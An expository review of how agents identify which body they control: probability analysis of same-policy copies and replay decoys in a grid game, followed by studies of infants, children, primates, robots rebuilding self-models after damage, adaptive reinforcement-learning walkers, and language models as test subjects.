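Take two squares, one belonging to the player and one to a copy, and suppose the player knows what each key does. Let π(*a*) be the probability that her policy chooses action *a* in the present situation. If the copy is in the same situation, it also chooses *a* with probability π(*a*). If the two choose independently, both pick *a* with probability π(*a*)², and the chance that they pick the same action, whichever it is, is

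P(match) = Σ π(*a*)².

If a policy chooses uniformly among four keys, the probability that the agent and its copy choose the same key is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the copy is no harder to detect than a random decoy. If the policy chooses one key with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the probability of a match is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. This sum is smallest when all the keys are equally likely, so any preference among the keys makes the copy harder to detect.

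The player learns nothing about which square is hers while both make the same moves. Once they differ, hers is the one that did what she commanded. If the copy matches her square on each press with probability *m*, it matches for *n* presses in a row with probability *m*ⁿ, and the first mismatch takes 1/(1 − *m*) presses on average.

| Probabilities of the four keys | Chance of a match | Average presses to the first mismatch | Presses until the copy is in step less than 5% of the time |
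|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0.25 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.94 | 17 | 50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | no mismatch | never |

*How long a same-policy copy stays in step with the agent, if both remain in equivalent situations and choose independently.*

### A copy that no observer can tell apart

In the last row, the policy is deterministic, so the same history of observations always leads to the same key press. Suppose both instances begin with the same memory and see the same overhead picture of two unmarked squares. They press the same key, both squares move the same way, and both instances see the same new picture. They therefore keep pressing the same keys for as long as their observations match.

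"The left square is mine" and "the right square is mine" predict the same movements at every step. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so an ideal observer keeps each at 1/2. Better memory or reasoning would not help, because the movements contain no evidence either way.

The player can still finish the game. If she steers the left square to the goal and receives her reward, that square was hers. If no reward comes, she can steer the other one there. Only one of the two instances receives the reward, so their observations then differ, but the player may already have steered the wrong square to the goal.

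Programmers can create such a pair by accident. Many programs always take the action with the highest score. Even a program that chooses at random usually computes its random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and two instances with the same seed draw the same numbers.

### What breaks the tie

Private randomness is the simplest remedy. If the two instances have different seeds, the player can press keys uniformly at random for a few steps. The copy will also press keys at random, since it runs the same policy, but after three presses the two squares will have made the same moves in only 1 of 64 trials on average.

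Different positions can also help the player identify her square, if the copy's moves depend on where its own square is. Suppose one square is to the left of the goal and one to the right, and the copy knows which is its own. The copy moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The player presses "right", and both squares move right, as she commanded. If the left square is hers, the copy moved the right square away from the goal, which had a probability of 0.1. If the right square is hers, the copy moved the left square towards the goal, which had a probability of 0.7. The odds are seven to one that the right square is hers. But if both instances are deterministic and see only the same unmarked picture, their choices can't depend on which instance controls which square, and the different positions don't help.

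The player can also make a mismatch more likely by departing from her habits. If the copy presses "right" 70% of the time, she has a 30% chance of a mismatch when she presses "right" and a 90% chance when she presses "up". Departing from her habits also makes a mismatch more informative when the squares don't always follow the key presses. Suppose, as before, that each square follows its key press 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random. The copy's square then goes right 61% of the time and in each other direction 13% of the time. If the player presses "right" and only one square goes right, the odds that it is hers are only about 3.6 to one (17 × 0.13/0.61), because the copy's square was likely to go right anyway. If she presses "up" and one square goes up while the other goes right, the odds that hers is the one that went up are about 80 to one (17 × 0.61/0.13).

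These figures assume that the copy keeps to its habits when the player departs from hers. But an exact copy would make the same change at the same time. If their shared policy contains the rule "when in doubt, press up", both squares will go up. Departing from her habits helps the player tell her square from the copy's only if she chooses the new move at random.

### Replays of a habitual route

Unlike a copy running the same policy, a recording cannot decide to do something unusual when the player does, because its moves are already fixed. Until she does something unusual, a replay can be just as hard to detect as a copy. If she made the recording in the same level with the same policy, each recorded move is an independent draw from the probabilities she is using now, and the chance of a match at each step is again Σ π(*a*)². Suppose her usual route to the goal takes eight presses, and she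 makes the habitual choice at each step with probability 0.97. The replay will then match her all the way to the goal about 62% of the time. If she makes a single press that she hardly ever makes at that point, the replay will almost certainly not match it.

A deterministic player in an unchanged level will match her own recording at every step, for the same reason that she matches a copy. The experimenter can distinguish the player from the recording by moving the goal or adding a wall. The player and a copy will both take a new route, but the recording will continue towards the old goal or run into the wall.

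This also explains why some decoy recordings are easy to reject. Stoytchev's robot easily distinguished its own arm from a recording of it because the live and recorded commands were both random. Infants' kicks are presumably less random, but they don't follow a fixed route either.

### Infants and recordings of their own legs

Bahrick and Watson tested five-month-olds with a replay decoy, showing them their own legs live on one screen and recorded on the other. They recorded each infant for four minutes, took the infant out of the seat to play for about five minutes, and then ran the test. Of the 20 infants, 18 looked longer at the recording. In the versions with another infant's legs, each infant saw a recording of the previous infant's live picture, so across the group the two screens showed similar amounts of kicking.

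The test against the infant's own recording lacked this safeguard. Infants might have kicked less in the second session because they were used to the seat, or more because they felt at ease. Bahrick and Watson noticed no such difference, but they relied on casual observation. The infants had also watched their legs live while the camera was recording, so they may have been tired of the live picture. That would explain why they preferred the recording, but only if they could tell it from the live picture.

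The reason infants would prefer the recording is less clear. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants find a live picture of their own legs dull because it adds nothing to what they already feel. They expected three-month-olds, who might still be learning about contingency, to prefer the live picture. Instead, 14 of 29 spent less than 40% of their looking time on the recording, 12 spent more than 60%, and three fell in between. Some infants that age may be more interested in themselves and some in other people, but the pattern could also mean that each infant favoured one side.

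Later experiments used a much more recent recording. In *Discrimination Between Real-Time and Delayed Visual Feedback of Self-Performed Leg Movements*, infants watched their legs live on two monitors for a minute, then one picture was delayed by three seconds. Such a short delay leaves little time for the infant's mood, posture or energy to change. Three-month-olds looked equally at both pictures. Six-month-olds tended to look longer at the delayed one, but this preference was statistically significant only in nine-month-olds.

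The preference at six months seems fragile. In *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, Zmyj found no preference for the delayed picture in one group. A second group was tested twice and preferred it both times, but the infants with the strongest preference in the first test did not consistently have the strongest in the second. Researchers therefore can't use the test to decide whether a particular infant has the ability.

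Infants can also show the opposite preference. In *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment*, infants looked more towards a shape that followed their own head movements, even when it lagged by 150 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds the preference was weaker in early trials and grew in later ones, perhaps because the infants were getting used to the delay. A reliable preference in either direction is evidence that infants can detect contingency. Equal looking is hard to interpret, because an infant who can tell the displays apart may find both equally interesting.

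### Children and stickers on a recording

In *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996) tested whether children recognize themselves in a replay, which is almost the opposite of telling a replay from live video. They filmed 42 children aged two to four playing a game, during which an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. The children watched the recording three minutes later. According to Suddendorf, none of the two-year-olds reached for the sticker, compared with 25% of the three-year-olds and 75% of the four-year-olds.

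In a second experiment, Povinelli and colleagues used instant photographs, and 37% of three-year-olds and 87% of four-year-olds reached up for the sticker. Almost all the children who failed could name the child in the photograph, and took the sticker off when they saw a mirror. In a third experiment, with children aged two and a half to three and a half, 67% passed with live video and 37% with delayed video.

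A player facing a replay decoy should reject the body that doesn't follow her movements. A child watching the recording also sees a body that doesn't follow her, but she has to realise that it is still evidence about her own head. A three-year-old who doesn't reach for the sticker on her head may have noticed that the child on the screen isn't moving with her, so her failure isn't evidence that a replay decoy would fool her.

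Povinelli and colleagues thought that the older children had acquired a sense of themselves as continuing through time. Suddendorf tested this by adding a task that did not involve the child's body. An experimenter secretly put a teddy bear in a box that the child could see only on the recording. This task was about as hard as the sticker task.

| Task with delayed video | Three-year-olds who passed | Four-year-olds who passed |
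|---|---|---|
| Finding the sticker on one's own head | 55% | 75% |
| Finding the teddy bear in the room | 50% | 80% |

*Results from Suddendorf, with 20 children in each age group.*

Children who passed one task were more likely to pass the other, and nearly all who failed with the recording succeeded with a mirror. Suddendorf concluded that young children have a general difficulty using surprising information from a recording to work out how things are now. The sample was small, but the sticker was no harder to find than the bear, which is evidence against a difficulty specific to the self.

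Older children also consider how old a recording is. Scientific American's *Are Very Young Children Stuck in the Perpetual Present?* describes a follow-up by Povinelli with a brief and an extremely long delay. Fewer than half of the three-year-olds reached up after either delay. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds reached up after the brief delay, but children of the same age tended not to after the long one. They seemed to understand that an old recording is little evidence of what is on their heads now. The chimpanzees that Hirata and colleagues tested similarly distinguished video delayed by a few seconds from an old recording.

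### Chimpanzees and monkeys with a cursor

Kaneko and Tomonaga (2011) gave chimpanzees a test much closer to the grid game. The chimpanzees moved a cursor with a trackball while a decoy cursor replayed movements from their own earlier play. They could pick out the cursor they controlled.

A chimpanzee might tell its own cursor from a replayed one without noticing which it controls, if the two differed visibly. Perhaps its own cursor tended to head more directly for the target. Banguet and Hood (2011), in *I control therefore I am*, describe a control test with the trackball disconnected. This should make the animal's choices worse only if it had relied on controlling the cursor rather than on a visual difference. The chimpanzees' success against replays can be explained by an ability to compare what they were doing with what they saw. The researchers who ran the experiments went further and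 concluded that chimpanzees are self-aware.

The chimpanzees did much worse when their cursor responded slightly late or moved at an angle to the direction in which they rolled the ball, and Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who* reports that they did worse than chance. With one decoy, an animal that had lost track of its cursor should be right about half the time, so to do worse it must choose the decoy systematically. The decoy was a replay of a cursor moving normally, which may have looked more like a cursor under the animal's control than its own late or angled one did. If so, the chimpanzees expected their cursor to respond in a particular way and didn't revise that expectation quickly.

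Kaneko suggested that factors that people pay little attention to may disrupt a chimpanzee's sense of control. But three of Hirata and colleagues' chimpanzees coped with video delayed by up to four seconds. They didn't have to choose between pictures and could use the sticker as a clue, so a delay may do more harm when the same screen also shows a decoy that isn't delayed.

In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys* (Couchman, 2012), people and monkeys moved an icon with a joystick while a second icon, the decoy, partially matched their movements. Unlike a replay, this decoy depended on what the player was doing at the time. In a grid version, the decoy could follow half of the player's presses and move at random otherwise. It would match each press with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which makes it harder to reject than the copy with a match probability of 0.52. Departing from habit would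 not help the player, because the decoy would follow unusual presses as often as usual ones, so the player could only keep pressing until it failed to match.

Couchman tested 40 students and only four rhesus monkeys, and both groups could identify the icon they controlled. Rhesus monkeys fail the mirror mark test, so an animal can find out what it controls without recognising its own reflection. The University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness Not Previously Attributed to Them* (2011) describes the study as the first of its kind in a species that had not passed the mirror test.

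Experimenters have to train animals for these tasks and reward correct choices, which makes the results harder to interpret. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, a framework for comparing such studies, warns that apparent effects of agency may overlap with instrumental learning (learning which actions bring rewards), reward preference or sensitivity to contingency. A monkey may have learnt that it gets food by choosing the icon that moves with its hand. This is enough for self-orienting, but it doesn't require the monkey to think of the icon as part of itself.

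### When people claim a replay as their own

People often mistake a replay for movement they control, and less often make the opposite mistake. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, asked 48 adults to rotate one hand anticlockwise while glasses hid it from view. For two seconds, a white dot on a screen either followed the hand or replayed the path from an earlier trial. Participants knew that the two were equally likely. They claimed control on 88% of the trials in which they had it and on 36% of the replay trials. Overall, they claimed control about 62% of the time, although they had it only half the time.

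Even an ideal observer with no inflated beliefs about her own powers can overestimate how often she is in control. Psychologists have often used such beliefs to explain illusions of control, as in classic experiments where people thought they were influencing a light that flashed at random. Suppose the screen has only one square, which obeys the player in half of the trials and replays her habitual moves in the other half. If each replayed move has a 0.52 probability of matching her press, a replay will match two presses in a row 27% of the time. After two matches, the odds that she is in control are 1 to 0.27, so she should say that she is. She will then claim control on every trial in which she has it and on 27% of the replay trials, or about 64% of all trials. All her mistakes are false claims of control, because a square under her perfect control always matches her presses, while a replay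 sometimes matches by chance.

Everyone in the experiment had to make the same circular movement, so replays often resembled the hand's current movement. Yon and colleagues measured this resemblance on each trial by correlating the path of the hand with the path of the dot. Participants were more likely to claim control when the correlation was higher, even among replay trials alone.

Yon and colleagues compared two models of how participants made their decisions. In both, participants gathered evidence from the correlation, but in one they could also start with a bias towards claiming control. The model without this bias explained 66.5% of the variation in how strongly people over-claimed, and adding predictions from the biased model raised this only to 66.9%. However, when the researchers simulated decisions from each participant's sensitivity to correlations, the average bias was −0.22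 on a scale where negative numbers mean over-claiming, compared with −0.71 in the real data. Chance correlations can therefore produce an illusion of control, but perhaps a smaller one than people have.

Someone else who acts like us can also confuse us about who caused what. *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one’s own* examines whether people who know that their own actions are moving a cursor still credit another person making similar movements, and whether they can credit both themselves and the other person at once. Crediting both would be a mistake in the grid game, since each square has only one controller. The computer-controlled wolves in Kumar and Srinivasan's experiments created a similar problem by chasing the same sheep as the participant, although they shared only her goal and not her way of choosing moves.

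### A robot whose model of others is a copy of its self-model

An agent can reject a same-policy copy by using its own policy to predict what the copy will do. Gold and Scassellati's robot Nico used a simple version of this idea. Nico compared three models for each object in view. One of them, its model of another agent, was a copy of its model of itself with one piece of information missing.

Nico had learnt that its own body appears to move with probability 0.73 when its motors are running and 0.11 when they are not. Its "animate other" model uses the same two numbers, but Nico can't sense whether the other agent's motors, or muscles, are active. It therefore has to average over both possibilities:

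P(movement) = P(active) × 0.73 + P(inactive) × 0.11.

Nico updates P(active) after each observation, using the probabilities that a resting agent will start moving and that a moving agent will stop. A model with this kind of unobserved state is called a hidden Markov model. Nico estimated these probabilities by counting how often its own motors started and stopped. This assumes that people, like the robot, tend to keep moving once they start.

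The self-model has an advantage mainly when a movement starts or stops. Nico's arm moved for about one second in every five. At nine observations a second, its motors would run for about 9 observations and rest for about 36, so the chance per observation would be about 1/9 that running motors stop and 1/36 that resting motors start. After a long rest, the probability of movement in the next observation is only about 0.13 under the "other" model, but 0.73 under the self-model if Nico's motors have just started. Seeing movement at that moment multiplies the odds of "self" over "other" by about 5.5. By the fourth observation of the same movement, the probability under the "other" model has also risen, and the factor is down to 1.2. An agent trying to identify its own body therefore learns more from several short movements than from one long one.

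Nico learnt these probabilities without labels. Gold and Scassellati initially set each probability of movement to 0.5 and gave these guesses the weight of about three seconds of data. Nico then watched its arm for four minutes, with lamps and passing students sometimes in view. The more likely an object was to fit a model, the more Nico let observations of that object influence the model. Nico often lost track of its arm and then treated it as a new object, but quickly classified it correctly again.

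In each of the 20 repetitions, Gold and Scassellati reset the probabilities and then fixed them after the four minutes. Besides the mirror, they tested Nico on Gold, whom it watched for two minutes. He sat almost still, drank from a bottle or juggled, without seeing how the robot classified him. Nico classified him as "animate other" every time, with high confidence throughout, and recognised its reflection just as reliably.

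Gold and Scassellati point out that their robot, Nico, did not complete the mirror mark test, because it never had to find a mark on its body. They argue that the results still show that an agent can recognise its own movements in a mirror without any understanding of other minds. This seems right, since Nico's model of other agents contains nothing about what they see, want or think.

Gold moved as he pleased, so he was easier to tell apart from the robot than a copy or a mimic would be. In an earlier test, Gold and Scassellati had asked a person to shake her hand as soon as the robot moved. In that test, Nico labelled any movement "self" if it began within a learnt interval after a command, and it mislabelled part of her hand in 15 of 44 trials. The delays between command and movement that it had learnt from varied by almost 400 milliseconds, so a quick person could sometimes react before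 the interval ended. Gold and Scassellati write that the three-model method makes far fewer errors when a person moves at the same time as the robot, but they don't report repeating the hand-shaking test.

Two Nicos side by side could usually each tell their own arm from the other's if they started their arm movements at different random times. If they used the same random seed, each would see the other's arm start and stop with its own motors and would class that arm as "self". The same would happen if their arms moved at the same times but in different directions, because Nico's classification depends only on whether an object is moving.

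### Testing a learning agent against itself

One test of AC-State came close to using same-policy copies, because the agent and the eight decoys all moved at random in a set of nine mazes. But an agent is easiest to distinguish from its copies when their policy is uniformly random, and each agent also stayed in its own maze.

The test is harder for a trained agent because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy less random as it improves. Suppose training raises the probability of an agent's most likely move from 0.7 to 0.97, with the rest split equally among the other three keys. An ideal observer watching the agent play would then need an average of 17 presses to tell it from its copy, instead of two. The agent could therefore do worse against copies after training even if its inference had not got worse. An experimenter should calculate Σ π(*a*)² from the agent's actual choices before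 attributing poor results to its inference. An agent that trained with copies might learn to begin each trial with a few random presses, since reward would favour policies that find their own square sooner.

The deterministic copy is a useful control. If the experimenter chooses the agent's square at random and gives both instances the same seed and observations, no agent can identify its square more than half the time before a reward arrives. An agent that does better must be using an unintended clue, such as the order in which the program draws the squares.

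## Changed controls and changed bodies

After a player has found her square, it may stop responding to the keys as she expects. The experimenter may have rearranged what the keys do, given her control of another square, or altered the square itself. Each change invalidates a different part of what she has learnt, so she recovers faster if she can work out which one has happened.

After a permutation, her square still depends on her key presses, but in a new way. For example, "left" might now always move it right. She has to relearn what each key does, but she still knows which square is hers and where it needs to go.

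When control passes to another square, as in the switching games of De Freitas and colleagues, the player's old square becomes a decoy. Its movements no longer match her key presses, and the mismatches follow no consistent pattern, while another square begins to match. The mapping from keys to movements is unchanged, so she needs about two presses to find her new body, as in the version of the game with known keys. She then needs a new route because that body is in a different place.

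A change of body can be harder to spot than a change of controls. If her square doubles in width, it still goes where she sends it but gets stuck at gaps it used to fit through. A robot with a locked knee can still move its other joints as before, but it veers or falls when it tries to walk. The agent can detect such a change when its body moves differently than it predicted, which may happen only in some places or postures. It can keep its identity and most of its control mapping, but it has to relearn what its body can do. A damaged robot may have permanently lost some abilities, so a fair test compares its performance with the best its damaged body could achieve.

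### Telling a swap from a change of square

One surprising move doesn't always show what has changed. Suppose the player thinks a swap of left and right is as likely as a transfer of control to one of the other three squares. She presses "left" and her square goes right. If no other square went left, control can't have passed to any of them, so the keys have changed. If exactly one went left, the odds are three to one in favour of a swap, because a transfer to either of the other two would have sent that square left. But if she thinks the experimenter could have rearranged the keys in any way, the same evidence slightly favours a transfer, since only 6 of the 23 possible rearrangements would have sent her square right.

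She can test this by pressing "left" again. Her old square will certainly go right again after a swap, but has only a one-in-four chance of doing so after a transfer.

If squares sometimes move the wrong way even when nothing has changed, she needs more evidence to detect a change. The square that moves as commanded 85% of the time moves in each other direction 5% of the time. If there is a 1% chance of a swap before each press, and the square goes right when she presses "left", the probability of a swap rises only to about 15%. It rises to 76% if the same thing happens on the next press, and to 98% after a third.

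### Three agents after a swap

Suppose control is perfect again and the goal is the whole left edge of a wide grid, so only left moves help. Three agents are each holding down "left" when the experimenter swaps the left and right controls.

One agent revises its mapping of keys to directions. Its first press of "left" after the swap moves it right, so it changes the entry for that key. It now has two keys listed as moving right and none as moving left. If it knows that no two keys share a direction, it tries "right" next and moves left. Its error rate drops from 100% to zero after one press.

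Another agent restarts its inference over all 96 combinations of body and mapping, using the surprising press as its first evidence. If it repeats that key until only one square fits, it makes an average of 1.8 more moves in the wrong direction. It then tries the other keys in turn, wasting one more press on average before it finds the one that moves left. Its chance of wasting a press is 100% on the first two presses, 86% on the third, 58% on the fourth, 27% on the fifth and 8% on the sixth. In total, it wastes an average of 3.8 presses, mostly to rediscover which square it controls.

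The last agent learns only from reward. It gets 1 point for a move to the left, −1 for a move to the right and 0 for any other move. It keeps an estimate of what each key earns and shifts that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. It presses the key with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random key otherwise. After seven bad results, its estimate for "left" falls below zero, and it then prefers "up" and "down", which score 0. It presses "right" only by chance, on one press in forty, and that key's estimate becomes the highest only after seven such presses. Its error rate therefore stays near 100% for about 280 presses, then drops sharply. A deep network's error curve would look different, but the network would also usually have to try "right" before reward could favour that key.

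The ranking of the agents depends on what changes. If control had passed to another square instead, the first agent would keep rewriting its mapping to fit a decoy's random moves, unless it also considered that it might have a new body. The agent that learns from reward would make no extra errors, because it never needed to know which square it controlled, and "left" would still move its new square left.

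### People who sense control and people who adapt

Experiments on human adaptation often rotate the controls. In *Perception and control*, Wen, Ishii and colleagues (2021) examined whether people who quickly sense a change in their control also adapt quickly to a rotation. They analysed data from 54 adults, who moved a dot with a mouse. In one task, the dot's direction blended participants' own movements with a recording. Their share of control either rose from zero or fell from 100%, by ten percentage points a second, and they pressed a key when they felt a change. On average, participants reported a gain at 65% control and a loss at 75%.

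In the other task, the dot moved at 90° to the mouse, clockwise in some trials and anticlockwise in others. With a clockwise rotation, moving the mouse left sends the dot up. Participants had 200 seconds per trial to touch as many targets as they could. Wen and colleagues counted the touches in each 20-second window and fitted the curve

*y* = *a* log(*x*) + *b*,

where *y* is the number of touches and *x* is the number of the window. The slope *a* measures how fast the participant improved, and *b* where she started.

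People who detected gains in control sooner also improved faster. Sensitivity to losses had no significant link with improvement. One explanation is that everyone notices a 90° rotation, so people differ mainly in how quickly they find the new relation between hand and dot. But the timing of people's reports also varied about twice as much for gains as for losses, which makes a link with gains easier to detect. Participants reported a gain in 19% of the trials that had none, so some may have responded early because they were eager to press the key. The study is also correlational, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that motor learning could instead influence the sense of control.

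Participants retained some of what they had learned about a rotation after a trial with the opposite one. When the first rotation returned, they made about twice as many touches in the first 20 seconds as they had the first time, but they didn't improve any faster after that. An agent could similarly store an old mapping instead of overwriting it, and so recover more quickly when the old controls return.

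Expecting to be in control may make small failures more noticeable. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with faces on a screen, people reported less control over their own face than over the experimenter's, even though their own face followed their movements slightly more accurately.

### Robots that rebuild a self-model

A 2006 experiment with a four-legged robot showed that a machine could infer its own structure and revise that inference after damage. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. It made a random movement, and its software generated 15 candidate self-models to explain how it had tilted. Each was a simulated body with its own arrangement of limbs. The software then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 rounds, the software used the best candidate to design a gait.

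After the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the software repeated the process, starting from the old model. This time it could change only the size of each limb, which made the search easier. After 16 movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 cm. With randomly chosen movements, the error was 4.6 or 5.6 cm, depending on the procedure. The robot then used the revised model to produce a new gait. The difference in errors shows that choosing informative movements helped, but both random procedures also built a self-model, so it doesn't show how well a robot without one would have done.

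Later self-models learn from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, software used such a model to distinguish a broken motor in a robot arm from a change in the arm's shape. Given a single 3D view of the arm, the software searched for the joint angles that best fit that view. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90° whatever the command. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the predicted shape was wrong. The software considered only these two kinds of change, and not both at once. Updating the model took 50 new views, compared with nearly 8,000 collected for the original.

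In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used only a camera mounted on a four-legged robot. One network predicted how a command would move the robot, and another measured its actual movement from the camera images. After the researchers replaced a leg with a broken one, the two networks' outputs differed and the robot veered to the right. The robot then moved at random for about 30 minutes (7,000 steps), and retraining on this data let it walk forward again.

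Some studies measure recovery mainly by how well a model predicts the robot's appearance. For example, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, bent one link of an arm, retrained the arm's self-model on 10 to 10,000 new images, and measured the difference between predicted and real images. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and noise in the images can harm both the model and recovery from damage, but that cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

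A model that matches even clean images well may still predict movement poorly. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models reproduced pictures of the arm about equally well, but their average errors in predicting the position of its tip were 2.5 mm and 34.2 mm. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored better on the pictures. Researchers should therefore test whether a damaged robot can reach or walk before concluding that it has recovered.

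In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) tested whether a soft robotic wrist could still perform a task after damage. The software estimates the forces on the wrist from how it deforms, and a robot arm uses those estimates to slide the wrist along a curved surface. The researchers burnt one of the wrist's six flexible actuators and cut another. The software already had 30 models of actuators with different kinds of damage, and it took 4.5 seconds to calculate the weighted mixture that best fitted 60 seconds of new data. The wrist then kept contact for 85% of the path, the same as before the damage. With the old model, it failed before the end. Because the arm that moved the wrist was undamaged, the test only required relearning how to sense forces.

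### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot can also recover from damage without diagnosing it. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used simulations of an intact six-legged robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and revises the estimates for similar gaits. It repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any other gait.

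| Robot and change | New data | Result after adaptation | Without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot from 2006, shortened leg | 16 movements | new gait | not a measured comparison |
| Arm in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, dead motor or added stick | 50 views, about 8 minutes of training | predicted shape matched the arm again | large prediction error |
| Hu, Chen and Lipson's four-legged robot, broken leg | 7,000 steps, about 30 minutes | walked forward | veered right |
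| Avtges and colleagues' soft wrist, burn and cut | 60 seconds | 85% contact | failed |
| Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot, damaged or missing legs | median of 8 trials, 66 seconds | 0.17–0.24 m/s | 0.03–0.05 m/s |

*Recovery after damage. The last robot adapts without revising a model of its body.*

The robots and tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods, but Cully and colleagues show that fast recovery doesn't require a diagnosis. Their robot did need knowledge of its original body, which the simulations had built into the map. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no gait that worked. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) similarly prepare hundreds of behaviours in a simulation of the intact robot. They note that most reinforcement learning methods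 either can't handle complex robots or take too long, sometimes hours.

Trial and error can also leave a robot worse off. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that tested up to ten gaits without returning to a starting position. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the gait chosen by Kim's method scored 0.086 higher than the robot's old gait and 0.106 higher than one chosen by a simpler method modelled on that of Cully and colleagues. The simpler method therefore did slightly worse on average than no adaptation. Unlike the simpler method, Kim's had learnt from simulated damage and received information about the present damage. Some of its lead may come from being given this information about the body instead of having to work it out.

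Avtges and colleagues argue that methods like these often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated one. They say self-modelling needs more data but can work after larger changes, and that the resulting model can also be used for sensing and planning.

### Policies that adapt within an episode

Some reinforcement learning agents adapt to a new body without further training. In *DMAP* (2022), Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis trained policies for four simulated walkers whose limbs changed in length and thickness at the start of each episode. In the widest range, each measurement could be up to 50% above or below normal. One policy received only the body's current state, such as its joint angles and speeds, while another also received the true measurements. When bodies varied by no more than 10%, the two policies did about equally well, so a single way of walking can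 handle small differences. With greater variation, the policy given the measurements did better.

A third policy, RMA, inferred its body from its last 30 states and actions, about half a second of movement. In the widest range, it earned an average reward of 966 on the four-legged Ant, compared with 974 for the policy given the measurements. On the one-legged Hopper, it earned 730, compared with 919. DMAP, which learns what to extract from the same kind of history without being given the true measurements, earned 960 on Ant and 953 on Hopper.

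A longer memory helps when bodies differ more. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy's memory covers up to about 18 seconds and can extend across several attempts, so it can use what happened before a fall. The paper tested the policy in simulation on ten new robots, scoring progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot. A policy that received a description of each robot's structure but remembered only 64 steps averaged 0.78. On real robots, the LocoFormer policy also adapted to a locked knee and to stilts, and it began to walk when wheels locked.

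These experiments changed the body but left each command connected to the same joint. Shuffling which joint each command moves would pose a different problem. Eight joints allow 40,320 arrangements, but an agent could identify the right one in seven tests by sending one command at a time and watching which joint moved. A walking robot might fall over before it finished. DMAP seems poorly suited to shuffled commands because it trains a separate controller for each joint, and a shuffle would connect most of those controllers to the wrong joints.

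### What the memory holds

The weights of these policies stay fixed during an episode, so anything a policy learns about a new body has to be in its memory. That memory might describe the body, for example by representing that the left knee doesn't bend. It might instead only summarize recent errors, such as a tendency to tip left, which calls for leaning right. Either would help the robot walk.

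The case for a description of the body is strongest for RMA, because it is trained to reproduce a code that another network computed from the true measurements. Liu and colleagues recorded the activity of an inner layer of LocoFormer while it controlled four versions of a humanoid robot. The activity was similar across versions at first, but within five seconds it formed a separate cluster for each one. The clusters could reflect a description of the body, but they could also reflect a summary of recent movement, since different bodies move and stumble differently.

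Chiappa and colleagues removed the information that DMAP extracts from its history. On the two-legged Walker, the average reward fell from 743 to 341 when bodies varied by up to 50%, and from 1,229 to 337 when they varied by only 10%. If this information only described the body, we would expect its loss to matter less when all the bodies were nearly the same. It probably also helps the walker keep its balance from moment to moment, and the pattern of connections that produces it changes with each stride. But the reward could also have fallen because the network had never had to act without this input, so the experiment can't show what the information represents.

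A better test would require a movement that the robot hasn't tried since its body changed. An experimenter could lock one knee, let the robot adapt by walking on flat ground, and then have it step onto a block. The policy would need to have been trained earlier, in many different bodies, to step onto blocks, so that the robot had the skill but no recent errors from that movement. The experimenter would compare its first attempt with those of two other robots with the same locked knee, one given an accurate description of its body and one whose memory has just been erased. If the robot's memory contains information about its body, it should do nearly as well on its first attempt as the robot given the description. If the memory contains only corrections for walking, the robot should do little better than the one with no memory, and improve only after it has made some mistakes on the block.

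## Language and vision-language models as test subjects

A language model is a neural network that has learnt to predict text, and a vision-language model takes in pictures as well. Both learn from huge amounts of human writing, including guides to video games, advice on finding out what a button does, and accounts of the mirror test. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover by trial and error the strategy of pressing a key twice to see which square repeats its move, but a language model may already have encountered it in its training data. A language model can also record its key presses and their results in its context, the text it receives before each answer, so it need not fail for lack of memory.

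Training on text makes a model's success harder to interpret. A model might pass a mirror test because it connects what it sees with what it does, or because it learned from text that the figure in a mirror is usually the viewer. Researchers can also ask a model which body is its own, which they can't do with infants or monkeys, but the answer may not match the body the model then controls.

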